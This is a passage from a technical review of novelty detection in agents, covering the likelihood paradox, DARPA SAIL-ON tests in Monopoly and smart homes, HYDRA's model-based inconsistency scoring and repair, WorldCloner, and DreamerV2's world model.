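*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) still treats the problem in normalizing flows as open. *The Signal in the Noise* tests whether the noise values that a flow recovers from an image fit the expected distribution, instead of testing the image's likelihood. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that likelihood ratios, complexity corrections and typicality tests all reduce a model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the responses from every node of a layered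 probability model and judges inputs in batches.

### An agent whose memory is a fitted density

Suppose the underwater vehicle fits a density model to its past camera images, then drives into a cloud of silt for the first time. The picture turns an almost uniform brown. Because the image is so simple, the model may assign it a higher likelihood than any reef image in the log. The novelty alarm would then not go off, even though the camera is no longer useful.

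The opposite error is mistaking something rare for something new, which Barto and colleagues warned about. Li and colleagues describe training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, in which cats and dogs are equally common. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that learns these frequencies would rank every dog as more suspicious than every cat. Similarly, a reef with hundreds of kinds of fish could keep setting off the vehicle's alarm after dozens of visits, because each exact scene is rare.

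As Le Lan and Dinh note, pseudo-counts don't depend on relabelling. A new silty frame can still look familiar, though. If the model already predicts plain images so well that training on the first silty frame raises that frame's probability by only 1 per cent, the pseudo-count is about 100 on the first visit.

An agent receives a stream of observations, while most of the image tests judge one input at a time. To detect the loaded die, the agent has to keep track of which faces came up. Adding up likelihoods over the stream would not expose it, because a fair-die model gives a six the same likelihood as any other face.

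## Hidden changes in Monopoly and smart homes

An agent that plays Monopoly normally assumes fair dice when judging which properties are worth buying, because the dice determine where players land. GNOME, a Monopoly simulator for research on novelty, lets an experimenter load the dice, raise the rents or rearrange the board between games without telling the players. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes how DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) used the simulator to test agents on changes their designers knew nothing about. DARPA's official summary of the programme, *SAIL-ON*, gives a military motive: AI systems that beat the best human chess players still adapt poorly to an adversary's surprise actions, changing weather or unfamiliar terrain.

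### Separate teams for agents and changes

Designers who choose the changes for their own tests can prepare for them, even without meaning to. Holder and colleagues say that such experiments misrepresent what an agent can do in an open world. SAIL-ON therefore divided the work between ten teams that designed agents and six evaluation teams that invented the changes and ran the tests. A firewall kept the changes secret from the designers. Each agent also had to work in several domains, so that a team couldn't tailor its method to one game.

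In Monopoly, a trial is a series of games. Kejriwal and Thomas give the example of a 40-game trial in which the first nine games are normal and the rest all contain the same change. The game in which the change first appears varies a little from trial to trial, and the designers don't know which it is. The agent sends a yes-or-no signal once it is confident that something has changed. The change can include a random element. For instance, the simulator may draw a new number of dice, from three to five, at the start of every game.

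The evaluators have the ground truth because they made the change and know when it began. They therefore don't need a dissimilarity function or a threshold to establish world novelty. To grade the agent, they only have to compare the time of its alarm with the time of the change.

This method counts every inserted change as novelty, so an alarm is correct whether or not the change matters. In Monopoly, players must own a whole colour group before they can build on it, and Boardwalk and Park Place form one group. Kejriwal and Thomas point out that if Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner can build there without owning Park Place, but if both properties turn lime green, an ordinary agent can carry on as before.

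The software can also reveal the answer, for example if an unfamiliar field appears in the simulator's data. Kejriwal and Thomas say the tests need some good faith. Agents may use only their prior model of the game and what any player could observe, and designers must not exploit cues in the data format.

### Scoring the alarms

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* defines three measures of detection: the share of trials detected correctly (with an alarm after the change begins and none before), the average delay in those trials, and the share of trials with a false alarm. In Monopoly, the delay is the number of changed games played before the alarm.

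Here are five invented trials of 40 games each:

| Trial | Change begins in game | Alarm in game | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | Correct | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | Correct | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 30 | Correct | 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 6 | False alarm | – |
| 5 | 10 | none | Missed | – |

The agent detected the change correctly in 60 per cent of trials and raised a false alarm in 20 per cent. Its average delay for correct detections was (3 + 0 + 21) / 3 = 8 games. If it had also missed the change in trial 3, its average delay would have improved to 1.5 games.

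Even the share of correct trials means little without the detection delay. An agent that ignored the games and raised an alarm in game 20 of every trial would get 100 per cent of trials correct here, with no false alarms and an average delay of 9.6 games.

### Eight types of change

The evaluators sorted their changes into a hierarchy, which they revised several times. The final version has eight types. Holder and colleagues illustrate them with chess:

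| Category | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | The board has more columns |
| Single entities | Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Single entities | Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Multiple entities | Interactions | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one's own |
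| Complex phenomena | Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Complex phenomena | Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Complex phenomena | Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Each type requires different evidence. An agent could spot the swapped rooks and bishops before the first move, but it would need a clock to notice the slower opponent.

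### A Monopoly agent that checks its expectations

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a Monopoly agent that looks only one step ahead. For each possible action, it estimates the value of the resulting position from the properties it owns, the rents it expects to collect and pay, and its chance of completing a colour group. These estimates depend on quantities such as rents and dice probabilities. The agent keeps a record of what each should be and treats a departure from it as a sign of novelty.

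The simulator reports some quantities directly, so the agent can compare them with its record at once. Others show up only when the agent acts. For example, it may have to sell a property to find out that the terms of sale have changed.

Dice require statistics. The agent can infer an extra die or extra sides from the rolls it sees, but a loaded die produces only familiar numbers. The agent therefore estimates the probability of each face, starting from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express prior beliefs about a set of probabilities. For a six-sided die, the most probable value for face i is

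θ_i = (n_i + α_i − 1) / (N + Σα_j − 6),

where n_i is the number of times the face has come up in N rolls, and the α values express the prior belief. If every α is 11, the prior counts as ten imagined rolls of each face. After 60 real rolls with 25 sixes, the estimate for six is (25 + 10) / (60 + 60), or about 0.29, compared with 0.17 for a fair die.

Unlike a likelihood score, this estimate can expose a loaded die because it keeps a separate tally for each face. However, it may need many rolls. If six comes up a quarter of the time instead of a sixth, the expected excess reaches three standard errors after about 180 rolls. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues don't give a rule for how far the estimate must move before the agent raises an alarm.

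An independent team evaluated the agent in trials of 100 games against three simple opponents. The paper uses an early version of the hierarchy with three types of change. Class novelties (CN) are new kinds of object or action, attribute novelties (AN) are changes to quantities such as rents or mortgage rates, and representation novelties (RN) are changes to the positions and colour groups of properties. "Detected" is the share of correctly detected trials, and "best rival" is the best result by any other SAIL-ON team on that measure. All figures are percentages.

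| Change | Detected | Best rival: detected | Games won | Best rival: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76 | 64 |
| Class, easy | 40 | 20 | 71 | 58 |
| Class, medium | 47 | 20 | 65 | 62 |
| Class, hard | 48 | 24 | 29 | 43 |
| Attribute, easy | 90 | 80 | 70 | 62 |
| Attribute, medium | 90 | 90 | 94 | 69 |
| Attribute, hard | 75 | 20 | 62 | 46 |
| Representation, easy | 52 | 3 | 75 | 58 |
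| Representation, medium | 32 | 13 | 78 | 51 |
| Representation, hard | 32 | 20 | 82 | 68 |

The agent did best at detecting attribute changes, which its record of expected values covers most directly. The percentages in the paper suggest about 30 trials per row (90.32 per cent, for example, is 28 out of 31), so differences of about ten points may be due to chance.

Detection rates and win rates were only weakly correlated, at about 0.17 across the nine rows. The agent detected only 32 per cent of hard representation changes but won 82 per cent of its games with them, more than it won under normal rules. It detected 48 per cent of hard class changes but won only 29 per cent of those games.

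One likely reason is that the agent evaluates positions using current values from the game. If a property moves or its rent rises, the evaluation can change automatically, even if the agent never signals a novelty. Some changes may also have made the game easier for this agent. The table can't confirm either explanation, because it doesn't separate games by whether the agent detected the change in that trial. The designers couldn't investigate the misses, because the evaluators were still keeping the changes secret when the paper appeared.

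### Rules as expectations

A record of values doesn't cover everything that can change in a game. Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, a team that overlaps with the 2021 one, built an agent that also compares the actual state of the board with the state it expected. (HYDRA, a planning agent from the same programme, monitors its expectations too.) The agent's knowledge lists each action's preconditions, which must hold before a player can take the action, and its effects. The agent signals a novelty if

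- the board has changed in an unexpected way although nobody acted,
- a player takes an action missing from the list,
- an action fails although its preconditions hold, or
- an action succeeds although a precondition doesn't hold.

Thai and colleagues give the example of a new rule that players must improve all the properties in a colour group in the same move. If an agent builds on only one property, the game cancels the improvement at the end of the move, and the agent finds the expected house missing. An agent that never builds unevenly would not discover the rule this way.

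An agent can also learn its expectations, so designers don't have to write them by hand. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) describes an agent that learns the rules from play and stores them as a graph. One rule might be that a player who rolls a five on Baltic Avenue moves to Vermont Avenue. Any link added to or lost from the graph counts as novelty. This assumes that the agent has already played enough games to discover every rule. Otherwise, an old rule it hasn't seen before could look like a change.

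### Surprisal in a smart home

A smart home uses sensor data to work out what its resident is doing. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, by Holder, Eaves and colleagues, presents a detector called OTACON for this task. A separate program, the classifier, labels each sensor record with one of eleven activities, such as cooking or sleeping. The data come from motion, door, light and temperature sensors in four real homes, and a generator trained on these data produces the extra days of data needed for the tests.

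OTACON first fits a probability model to records from normal life in the home. The data form a table with a row for each record and a column for each feature, such as the time of day or the number of readings from a particular sensor. The model groups columns that vary together, then sorts the rows into categories separately for each group of columns. The data determine the number of groups and categories, and the model reserves some probability for categories that haven't yet appeared in the data.

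OTACON then computes the surprisal of each new record x:

s = −ln p(x).

A record with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6, and one with a probability of 0.0001 has a surprisal of 9.2. A single high value may only mean that the person got up at an odd hour. OTACON therefore passes the stream of surprisals to a change-point detector, which gives a probability for each possible number of days since the pattern of surprisals last changed. When the probability of a recent change exceeds a threshold, OTACON reports a change and dates it using the most probable number of days. For example, if that number is six on day 47, OTACON places the change at about day 41. It can then retrain the classifier on data from after that date.

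A change-point detector can respond to a fall in surprisal as well as a rise, whereas CUSUM as described earlier adds up only increases. Unfamiliar data can have a higher likelihood than normal data, as the house numbers did, so a steady stream of such data could set off the alarm by lowering surprisal.

Holder, Eaves and colleagues justify the method by noting that two models are identical if they give every observation the same likelihood. This is true, but OTACON has a model only of the normal world. Two different processes can produce the same stream of surprisals under a single model, as the fair and loaded dice do.

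Each trial covered 200 days. The evaluators introduced one change at a random point between days 30 and 50, and it lasted until the end of the trial. They ran 90 trials for each of eight types of change, and didn't tell OTACON's developers what the changes were until after the evaluation. Delays are in days.

| Type | Change in the home | Correctly detected | False alarm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
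| Objects | Extra sensors start working | 17% | 0% | 103.0 |
| Agents | The person's routine jumps ahead by months | 94% | 3% | 13.5 |
| Actions | Another person's data replace some or all of the resident's | 90% | 2% | 6.5 |
| Relations | The sensors in one room stop working | 17% | 1% | 95.2 |
| Interactions | Visitors are present | 91% | 9% | 0.9 |
| Rules | Cooler air sets off motion sensors at random | 57% | 11% | 36.5 |
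| Goals | The person pretends to go out | 87% | 0% | 18.7 |
| Events | The day's activities run faster | 22% | 0% | 48.2 |

Always raising the alarm on day 50 would have been correct in every trial, with an average delay of about ten days. This rule matches or beats OTACON on all three measures for six of the eight types. OTACON couldn't have used it, because it did not know the range of starting dates, but the comparison shows how slow some of its detections were. Holder, Eaves and colleagues recognise that an agent could improve its scores by waiting, so they withhold the correct activity labels until the agent raises an alarm.

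They attribute the poor results for objects, relations and, to some extent, events to the small effect these changes have on the classifier's accuracy. They call such changes nuisance novelties, though Boult and colleagues' term for them would be "managed".

The explanation is surprising for a detector based on sensor data. If a sensor produced only zeros in training and then starts producing other readings, surprisal should rise however well the classifier performs. Holder, Eaves and colleagues say that the shift in the data makes this change easier to detect. Their published algorithm raises the alarm based on surprisal alone, but they also describe monitoring the classifier's outputs and performance, and retraining only when performance suffers. If the alarm in the tests also depended on performance, that would explain the misses.

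They also tested IncKS, which compares each sensor feature's distribution with its earlier distribution and was set to raise an alarm when at least 60 per cent of the features had shifted. IncKS did better than OTACON on the cooler air, with 90 per cent correct detections, fewer false alarms and a shorter delay. With the other changes, it often raised the alarm too early. The false alarm rate depended mostly on the home. False alarms occurred in 63 to 78 per cent of trials in one home and 88 per cent in another, but in only 9 to 14 per cent in the other two. A fixed rule for how much a feature may vary can therefore work in one home and cause false alarms in another.

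### A falling task score

An agent could also watch its own results. This is easy because many tasks already provide a score, and it requires no model of the world. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) raises an alarm when a classifier's error rises far enough above its earlier level. In the smart homes, accuracy varied so much from day to day that DDM with its default settings raised a false alarm in every trial. Even after tuning, it did so in 76 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the type of change.

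*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) explains why rewards are difficult to monitor. Standard tests assume independent samples from the same distribution, but in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, rewards are correlated over hundreds of steps and their variance changes during an episode. Comparing each episode's total reward avoids some of this difficulty, but the monitor must then wait for an episode to end and loses information about what happened within it.

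Greenberg and Mannor instead weight the rewards according to how they vary together in normal episodes:

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X.

X is the list of rewards, Σ is their covariance matrix, and 1 is a list of ones. The test raises an alarm when s falls below a threshold set by resampling normal episodes. If two rewards are independent and have variances of 1 and 9, the formula gives s = X₁ + X₂/9, so the noisier reward counts for less. If both rewards then fall by 1, their plain sum falls by 0.63 of its standard deviations, while s falls by 1.05 of its own. The weighting is optimal if the rewards are jointly normal and the change lowers every reward by the same amount. The test can also raise the alarm before an episode ends. In experiments, it was more powerful than standard tests, often by orders of magnitude.

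Monopoly provides a monitor with much less information, because each game produces only a win or a loss. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent won 76 per cent of normal games and 62 per cent after hard attribute changes. A drop of this size takes about 70 games to reach three standard errors, and a trial has only 100. After hard class changes, the win rate fell to 29 per cent, and about seven games would be enough. After hard representation changes, the agent won more often than before, so a monitor looking for a fall would not raise an alarm. Peng and colleagues expect performance to drop after most changes but note that some are irrelevant to how the agent plays.

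### What the organisers learned

Performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, so Holder and colleagues recommend balancing effort between detecting a change and coping with it.

In the smart-home tests, detecting a change mattered more when the change did harm. When extra sensors started working or one room's sensors failed, OTACON detected the change in only 17 per cent of trials, but its average accuracy afterwards was still about 4 per cent higher than an ordinary classifier's before the change. When there were visitors in the home, OTACON's alarm gave it access to new labels, and it then reached roughly one and a half times the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, which never retrained.

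Some teams also built agents that could identify the type of change, but Holder and colleagues report that this did not significantly help the agents adapt. They also found that interactive tasks differ fundamentally from perceptual ones. A Monopoly agent can investigate a suspected rule change by trying an action, but a smart-home classifier can't affect the home and has to request labels.

The evaluators found no clear way to measure in advance how difficult a task would be. In the smart homes, changes graded as harder tended to be easier to detect, because they lowered accuracy more. When the resident pretended to go out, OTACON recovered faster at the harder levels, probably because the extra false departures gave it more examples to learn from.

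Holder and colleagues consider secrecy essential for building open-world agents, but acknowledge that hidden changes also make it difficult for peer reviewers to verify the results. Publishing test materials makes verification easier. GNOME and an example generator of changes are public, and Holder, Eaves and colleagues have released their smart-home generator and the data for repeating their trials. However, once designers can study a set of changes, it no longer tests how their agents respond to something nobody told them about.

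## A planner's hand-written model as the reference in HYDRA

The Monopoly agents checked their expectations about rents, dice and the effects of moves one at a time. An agent that balances or throws things needs expectations that change from moment to moment, which it can calculate from a model of how its world works. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes such an agent, HYDRA. HYDRA plans with a model that its designers write by hand, then uses the same model to check whether the plan turned out as predicted.

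HYDRA has versions for three tasks. In CartPole++, the agent balances a pole on a cart that moves on a plane. Science Birds is a version of Angry Birds, in which the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs sheltering in structures. In PogoStick, the agent gathers materials and crafts a pogo stick in a version of Minecraft.

### A language for actions, processes and events

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. To predict where a sequence leads, it needs each action's preconditions and effects. Planning researchers often write these in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In earlier versions of PDDL, only the agent's actions can change the world. PDDL+, which Fox and Long introduced in 2006, adds processes and events, which the agent doesn't control. A process changes quantities continuously for as long as its preconditions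 hold, and an event changes the state instantly as soon as its preconditions hold.

In Science Birds, launching a bird is an action, its flight is a process, and its collision with a wooden block is an event. A simplified flight process could look like this:

```
(:process flying
  :parameters (?b - bird)
  :precondition (and (released ?b) (not (landed ?b)))
  :effect (and
    (increase (x ?b) (* #t (speed_x ?b)))
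    (increase (y ?b) (* #t (speed_y ?b)))
    (decrease (speed_y ?b) (* #t (gravity)))))
```

The symbol #t stands for elapsed time. While the bird is in the air, its position changes in proportion to its speed, and gravity steadily reduces its upward speed. Gravity is a single number set elsewhere in the model.

HYDRA can observe where the pigs and blocks are, but not how strong gravity is or how much damage a pig can take. It assumes values for these, such as 9.8 for gravity and 10 life points for a pig, and can detect a wrong value only through its consequences.

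### From a plan to an alarm

HYDRA combines its observations with these assumptions and searches for a plan. It carries out the plan and records the states it observes. It also simulates the same actions from the same starting state, which gives the states it should have observed. The inconsistency score is the average discounted distance between the two series:

C = (1/n) Σ γ^i ‖ s_i − ŝ_i ‖.

Here s_i is the observed state at step i, ŝ_i is the expected state at that step, n is the number of states, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the model is perfect and there is no noise, C is zero. In practice, sensor and rounding errors accumulate over a plan, and the discount keeps them from dominating the score.

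Suppose a bird leaves the slingshot with an upward speed of 28 and a horizontal speed of 28, and gravity has risen from 9.8 to 14 without HYDRA's knowledge. This invented example uses height as the only state variable and γ = 0.9:

| Time | Expected height | Observed height | Gap | Discounted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 23.1 | 21.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
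| 3 | 39.9 | 21.0 | 18.9 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 33.6 | 0 | 33.6 | 22.0 |

The discounted gaps add up to 44.5, and dividing by the five states gives C = 8.9. The gap grows with the square of the time, so most of the evidence comes late in the flight, where the discount is heaviest. With γ = 0.5, the score would be only 1.5. The discount therefore suppresses changes that take time to show, along with accumulated noise.

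The designers adapt the distance measure to each task. For CartPole++, they use the cart's position and the pole's angles, with a threshold of 0.009. For Science Birds, each shot adds 50m + Δh to the score, where m is the number of pigs whose survival or death the model predicted wrongly, and Δh is the error in the bird's predicted greatest height. In the example, the model predicts that the bird will peak at 40 and kill a pig at a distance of 160. The bird peaks at 28 and lands at 112, and the pig survives, so the score is 50 + 12 = 62, above the threshold of 10. In PogoStick, the score is mainly the difference in the number of objects, and HYDRA reports novelty when it exceeds 2.

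Mohan and colleagues set these thresholds by hand after looking at normal trials. Their equations for a cart and pole are fairly accurate, but their model of Science Birds, a game full of colliding objects, is much rougher, so they set its threshold high.

HYDRA has two other monitors, one of which checks for unknown objects. PogoStick labels every object with its type, so the agent only has to look up the label in a list. In Science Birds, a classifier assigns each object to one of 13 known types, and the monitor flags the object if the classifier's confidence is below 0.65. The other monitor, which only the Science Birds agent has, uses a neural network to predict the reward for each shot and treats a large difference between the predicted and actual reward as a sign of novelty.

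The rule for combining the monitors depends on the task. The CartPole++ agent uses only the inconsistency score. In PogoStick, either an unknown object or a high inconsistency score triggers the alarm. In Science Birds, an unknown object also triggers it, but the inconsistency score or the reward error must exceed its threshold for more than three consecutive episodes. A single unlucky shot therefore can't cause an alarm through those two monitors, but HYDRA needs at least four episodes to report a change in gravity.

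### How a repair identifies the change

After an alarm based on inconsistency, HYDRA searches for a version of its model that would have predicted what it observed. The designers list the quantities it may adjust and a step size for each. In Science Birds, these are gravity (in steps of 0.1), the bird's launch speed (in steps of 1) and a multiplier for the pigs' life points (in steps of 50). HYDRA changes one quantity by one step, simulates the old plan again and recalculates the inconsistency score. It then adjusts the resulting models further, preferring those with low scores and few steps, and stops when the score falls below the threshold.

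The repair also describes what is new. In one test, Mohan and colleagues made the cart in CartPole++ ten times heavier. HYDRA found a repair that added 9.0 to the cart's assumed mass of 1.0 and left the pole's length and mass, the push force and gravity unchanged.

A repair can still attribute the novelty to the wrong cause. In the bird example, suppose the pig has a radius of 4. Raising the model's gravity to 10.4 would bring the score below 10, because the simulated bird would then miss the pig and peak within 10 units of the real one. The search would stop there, far from the true value of 14. Reducing the launch speed from 39.6 to 37.6 would also work, and would take two steps instead of six, so HYDRA would probably attribute the change to the slingshot. The bird's peak and landing point depend only on the square of its speed divided by gravity, so they can't be used to distinguish a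 weak launch from strong gravity. The timing of the flight could be used to distinguish them, but the Science Birds score doesn't include it.

HYDRA can correct a poor repair after further shots. When Mohan and colleagues increased gravity in Science Birds, HYDRA adjusted its value for gravity and recovered. In CartPole++, it sometimes found a wrong repair after one episode and replaced it after later ones.

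HYDRA can also restrict each repair to a single quantity. For the heavier cart, this reduced the average search time from 19 to 1.34 seconds. The restriction depends on the assumption, used in all the tests, that only one thing changes and that the change lasts.

### What the tests found

Mohan and colleagues tested the unknown-object monitor on six types of Science Birds level with new objects or characters, playing each type ten times. They report that it detected all six with 100 per cent accuracy, but they also mention a new orange bird that the agent never reported because the classifier mistook it for a red one. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the orange bird was not among the six.

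They tested the reward monitor on individual shots from normal and changed levels:

| Change in Science Birds | AUC |
|---|---|
| New styrofoam block | 0.536 |
| New orange bird | 0.536 |
| New object that teleports birds | 0.530 |
| Magician turns objects into pigs | 0.855 |
| Butterfly gives nearby pigs more life points | 0.865 |
| Blue bird splits into five | 0.546 |
| Gravity stops affecting birds | 0.909 |
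| Radioactive area kills birds | 0.764 |
| Storm pushes birds | 0.528 |

The monitor did little better than chance on five of the nine changes, including the orange bird that the classifier had missed. On the other four, it ranked changed shots above normal ones fairly well. The threshold needed to avoid every false positive on these four ranged from 1.86 to 2.97, so the threshold of 2.0 that Mohan and colleagues suggest would produce some false positives on three of them.

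HYDRA's inconsistency monitor was evaluated only through the repairs it triggered, with no detection rate, false positive rate or delay reported. In CartPole++ and Science Birds, trials lasted 30 episodes and the change came after the seventh. Each agent ran ten trials with the heavier cart in CartPole++ and five with the gravity change in Science Birds. The PogoStick results come from three 50-episode trials with the change present from the start.

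| Task | Change | Response |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole++ | Cart ten times heavier | Performance fell to about 40% and recovered in as few as six episodes |
| CartPole++ | Push force doubled | Repaired to 20 or 21 (true value 20) |
| CartPole++ | Gravity raised to 20 | No repair |
| CartPole++ | Gravity raised to 40 | One repair attempt in 30% of trials |
| CartPole++ | Gravity raised to 80 | Repeated attempts, none successful |
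| Science Birds | Gravity increased | Score rose at once; performance recovered by episode 28 |
| PogoStick | Two, three or five times as many logs from a tree | Model updated by the next episode |

In CartPole++, HYDRA attempts a repair after every alarm, so the number of attempts is a rough measure of how often it detected the change. It apparently never detected a doubling of gravity, and it detected a fourfold increase in fewer than a third of trials. Gravity has little effect on a pole that is almost upright, which may be why the score stayed low. Even when HYDRA missed the change, the agent performed nearly as well as before.

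Doubling the push force, however, cut HYDRA's reward by 80 to 90 per cent, whereas Boult and colleagues' simple CartPole agent had coped with wrong push forces. HYDRA may be more sensitive to the force because it plans sequences of up to 200 steps, but that does not explain why it tolerates a change in gravity.

In Science Birds, the score responded immediately to stronger gravity, but the time HYDRA took to find a useful repair varied widely between trials. HYDRA also failed some levels before anything had changed. *Heuristic Search For Physics-Based Problems* (2023), which introduced HYDRA's model of the game, found that the system did best on simple levels that require very accurate shots. This suggests that the model predicts a bird's flight better than it predicts what happens when the bird hits a structure.

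The extra logs in PogoStick made the task easier, and HYDRA's average score per episode rose from about 10,000 to 15,000. A tree normally yields two logs. With the yield doubled, the first tree gives a surplus of two logs, which doesn't exceed the threshold, but the second brings the surplus to four.

### Checking the effects of each action

HYDRA needs a threshold because its score is a distance. An agent that represents its world as a set of facts can look for contradictions instead. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) describes such an agent, built at Tufts University for the pogo-stick task. After each action, the agent adds the expected effects to its knowledge base, senses its whole environment and compares what it senses with the knowledge base.

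In one test, a fence appeared around the crafting table just as the agent obtained its last ingredient. The knowledge base listed air in those positions and didn't list "fence" as a material. The agent reported a novelty, assumed it could break the fence as it could other materials, and made a new plan. An agent told to expect a fence also reported a novelty when the fence didn't appear.

An independent team then devised 180 scenarios without telling the designers what they were. In each trial, the agent had to craft the pogo stick 1,000 times, and the change began at a random point. The table gives the share of novelties detected. Difficulty refers to how hard it was to make use of the novelty, not to detect it.

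| Change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class of object | 98.4% | 100% | 89.8% |
| Changed property of a known object | 68.1% | 64.0% | 65.3% |

The agent never raised a false alarm, and it detected 84.5 per cent of the novelties. Muhammad and colleagues had expected it to detect all of them. They found that the evaluators had changed things the agent had no expectations about, such as the material of the boundary walls. The agent can recognise a new class of object by its unfamiliar name, but a changed property can contradict its knowledge base only if it keeps track of that property. Muhammad and colleagues don't report detection delays.

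In the later version of this architecture, Goel and colleagues also treat the planner's failure to find a plan for a goal that should be achievable as a sign of novelty. They add two learned detectors for things the symbolic facts leave out. An autoencoder reconstructs the agent's current view and flags images with a large error, and a second network estimates how likely another character's actions are, given that character's type. The autoencoder could in principle detect a change in the walls, but it outputs only the time of the anomaly, which makes it hard for the agent to respond. Goel and colleagues also suggest choosing its threshold with labelled examples of novel images, which is open to Zollicoffer and colleagues' objection about unanticipated changes.

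### Learning the rules from experience

WorldCloner learns its symbolic rules instead of having designers write them. Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, tested it in small grid worlds with keys, doors and lava. Each rule has a range of states, an action and the resulting change. If moving forward works in column 2 and later in column 6, WorldCloner extends the rule to cover columns 2 to 6. If the agent then bumps into a wall in column 4, WorldCloner splits the range around that column and adds a rule for the wall.

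In an empty grid, the rules predicted the next state almost perfectly after about 2,000 training steps. Once training ends, WorldCloner stops updating its rules and signals a novelty if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if the same state leads to a failed prediction on more than two consecutive visits. This gives some protection against one-off errors, but the agent could still mistake a gap in its training for a change. If it never visited column 4 during training, the wall that was already there would violate the stretched rule every time the agent hit it.

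In one test, a door that used to open with a yellow key now needs a blue one. When the yellow key fails, the observation contradicts the rule for unlocking. WorldCloner replaces that rule with one in which the yellow key has no effect. It needs only a single observation to write the new rule, which shows what has changed, as a HYDRA repair does.

Balloch and colleagues measured how quickly WorldCloner adapted, averaged over three runs, not how often it detected a change. In one maze, they made deadly lava harmless, which opened a shorter route to the goal. WorldCloner took more than 25,000 steps to react. Its rule about lava was wrong once the lava changed, but the agent had little chance to discover this because it kept using its old route, which still worked.

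### Limits of an explicit model

An explicit model needs no record of similar cases, so HYDRA can judge a shot it has never made before. Any of the three agents could also notice that a familiar button has a new effect, which a memory of visited states can't reveal. But HYDRA's designers have to supply the model, the variables in the score, the threshold and the list of adjustable quantities. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that this manual work is a limitation, although the overall method is the same in each task.

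These choices limit detection and explanation in different ways. Suppose a steady sideways wind starts to blow in Science Birds. It doesn't change the bird's greatest height, so the inconsistency score can rise only if a pig unexpectedly survives or dies. If that happens often enough, HYDRA will correctly raise an alarm, but its search for an explanation can adjust only gravity, launch speed or the pigs' life points. It might therefore find a wrong explanation that fits. Mohan and colleagues hope to allow repairs to add and remove whole processes and events, which would let HYDRA represent wind but also give the search many more candidates to test.

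Writing more rules wouldn't help an agent that never goes near the lava. It would have to leave its usual route occasionally to test rules it has no reason to doubt yet. Balloch and colleagues call for exploration methods that weigh such tests against following the best known policy. Goel and colleagues' agent can set itself goals for exploring, but when it has a task to finish, it mostly limits exploration to novelties that obstruct the task, and a harmless shortcut doesn't obstruct it.

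## A learned world model as the reference in DreamerV2

HYDRA's designers could write a model of Science Birds because they knew roughly how birds fly and blocks fall. When an agent sees only a screen of pixels, writing such a model by hand is rarely practical, so the agent has to learn one. WorldCloner learned symbolic rules for small grids. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which instead trains a neural network to predict the agent's next situation from its past. Zollicoffer and colleagues use this network to detect novelty in the open-world sense.

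### Two estimates of the same state

DreamerV2 learns its world model from images, actions and rewards recorded during its own play. The policy then trains on 15-step sequences generated by the model. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV2 was the first agent to reach human-level performance on a benchmark of 55 Atari games by training inside a learned world model. The agent still needs the model after training, because its policy takes the model's internal state as input rather than the image. A novelty detector that uses this state therefore adds little computation.

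At each step t, the model handles three quantities:

- x is the current image.
- h is a list of numbers that summarises the history. The network computes it from the previous h, the previous z and the last action, so it contains nothing from the current image.
- z is the latent state, a compact description of the present situation. It consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Nobody tells the network what the variables should stand for.

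The network estimates z twice. The prior, p(z | h), predicts the situation from the history alone, before the image arrives. The posterior, p(z | h, x), uses both the history and the image. Each estimate assigns a probability to every possible value of every variable in z.

During training, the network learns to reconstruct the image and predict the reward from h and z. The loss also penalizes any difference between the prior and the posterior. Most of this penalty (a weight of 0.8) moves the prior towards the posterior, and the rest moves the posterior towards the prior. Hafner and colleagues chose unequal weights because predicting the next state is hard, and they didn't want poor early predictions to make the posterior worse. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the two parts as separate losses, one that trains the model to predict accurately and one that keeps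 the posterior close to what the model can predict.

By the end of training, the two estimates should be close in situations the agent has practised. A large difference means that the image did not match the prediction.

### KL divergence and Bayesian surprise

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q over the same values is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(z) ln (P(z) / Q(z)).

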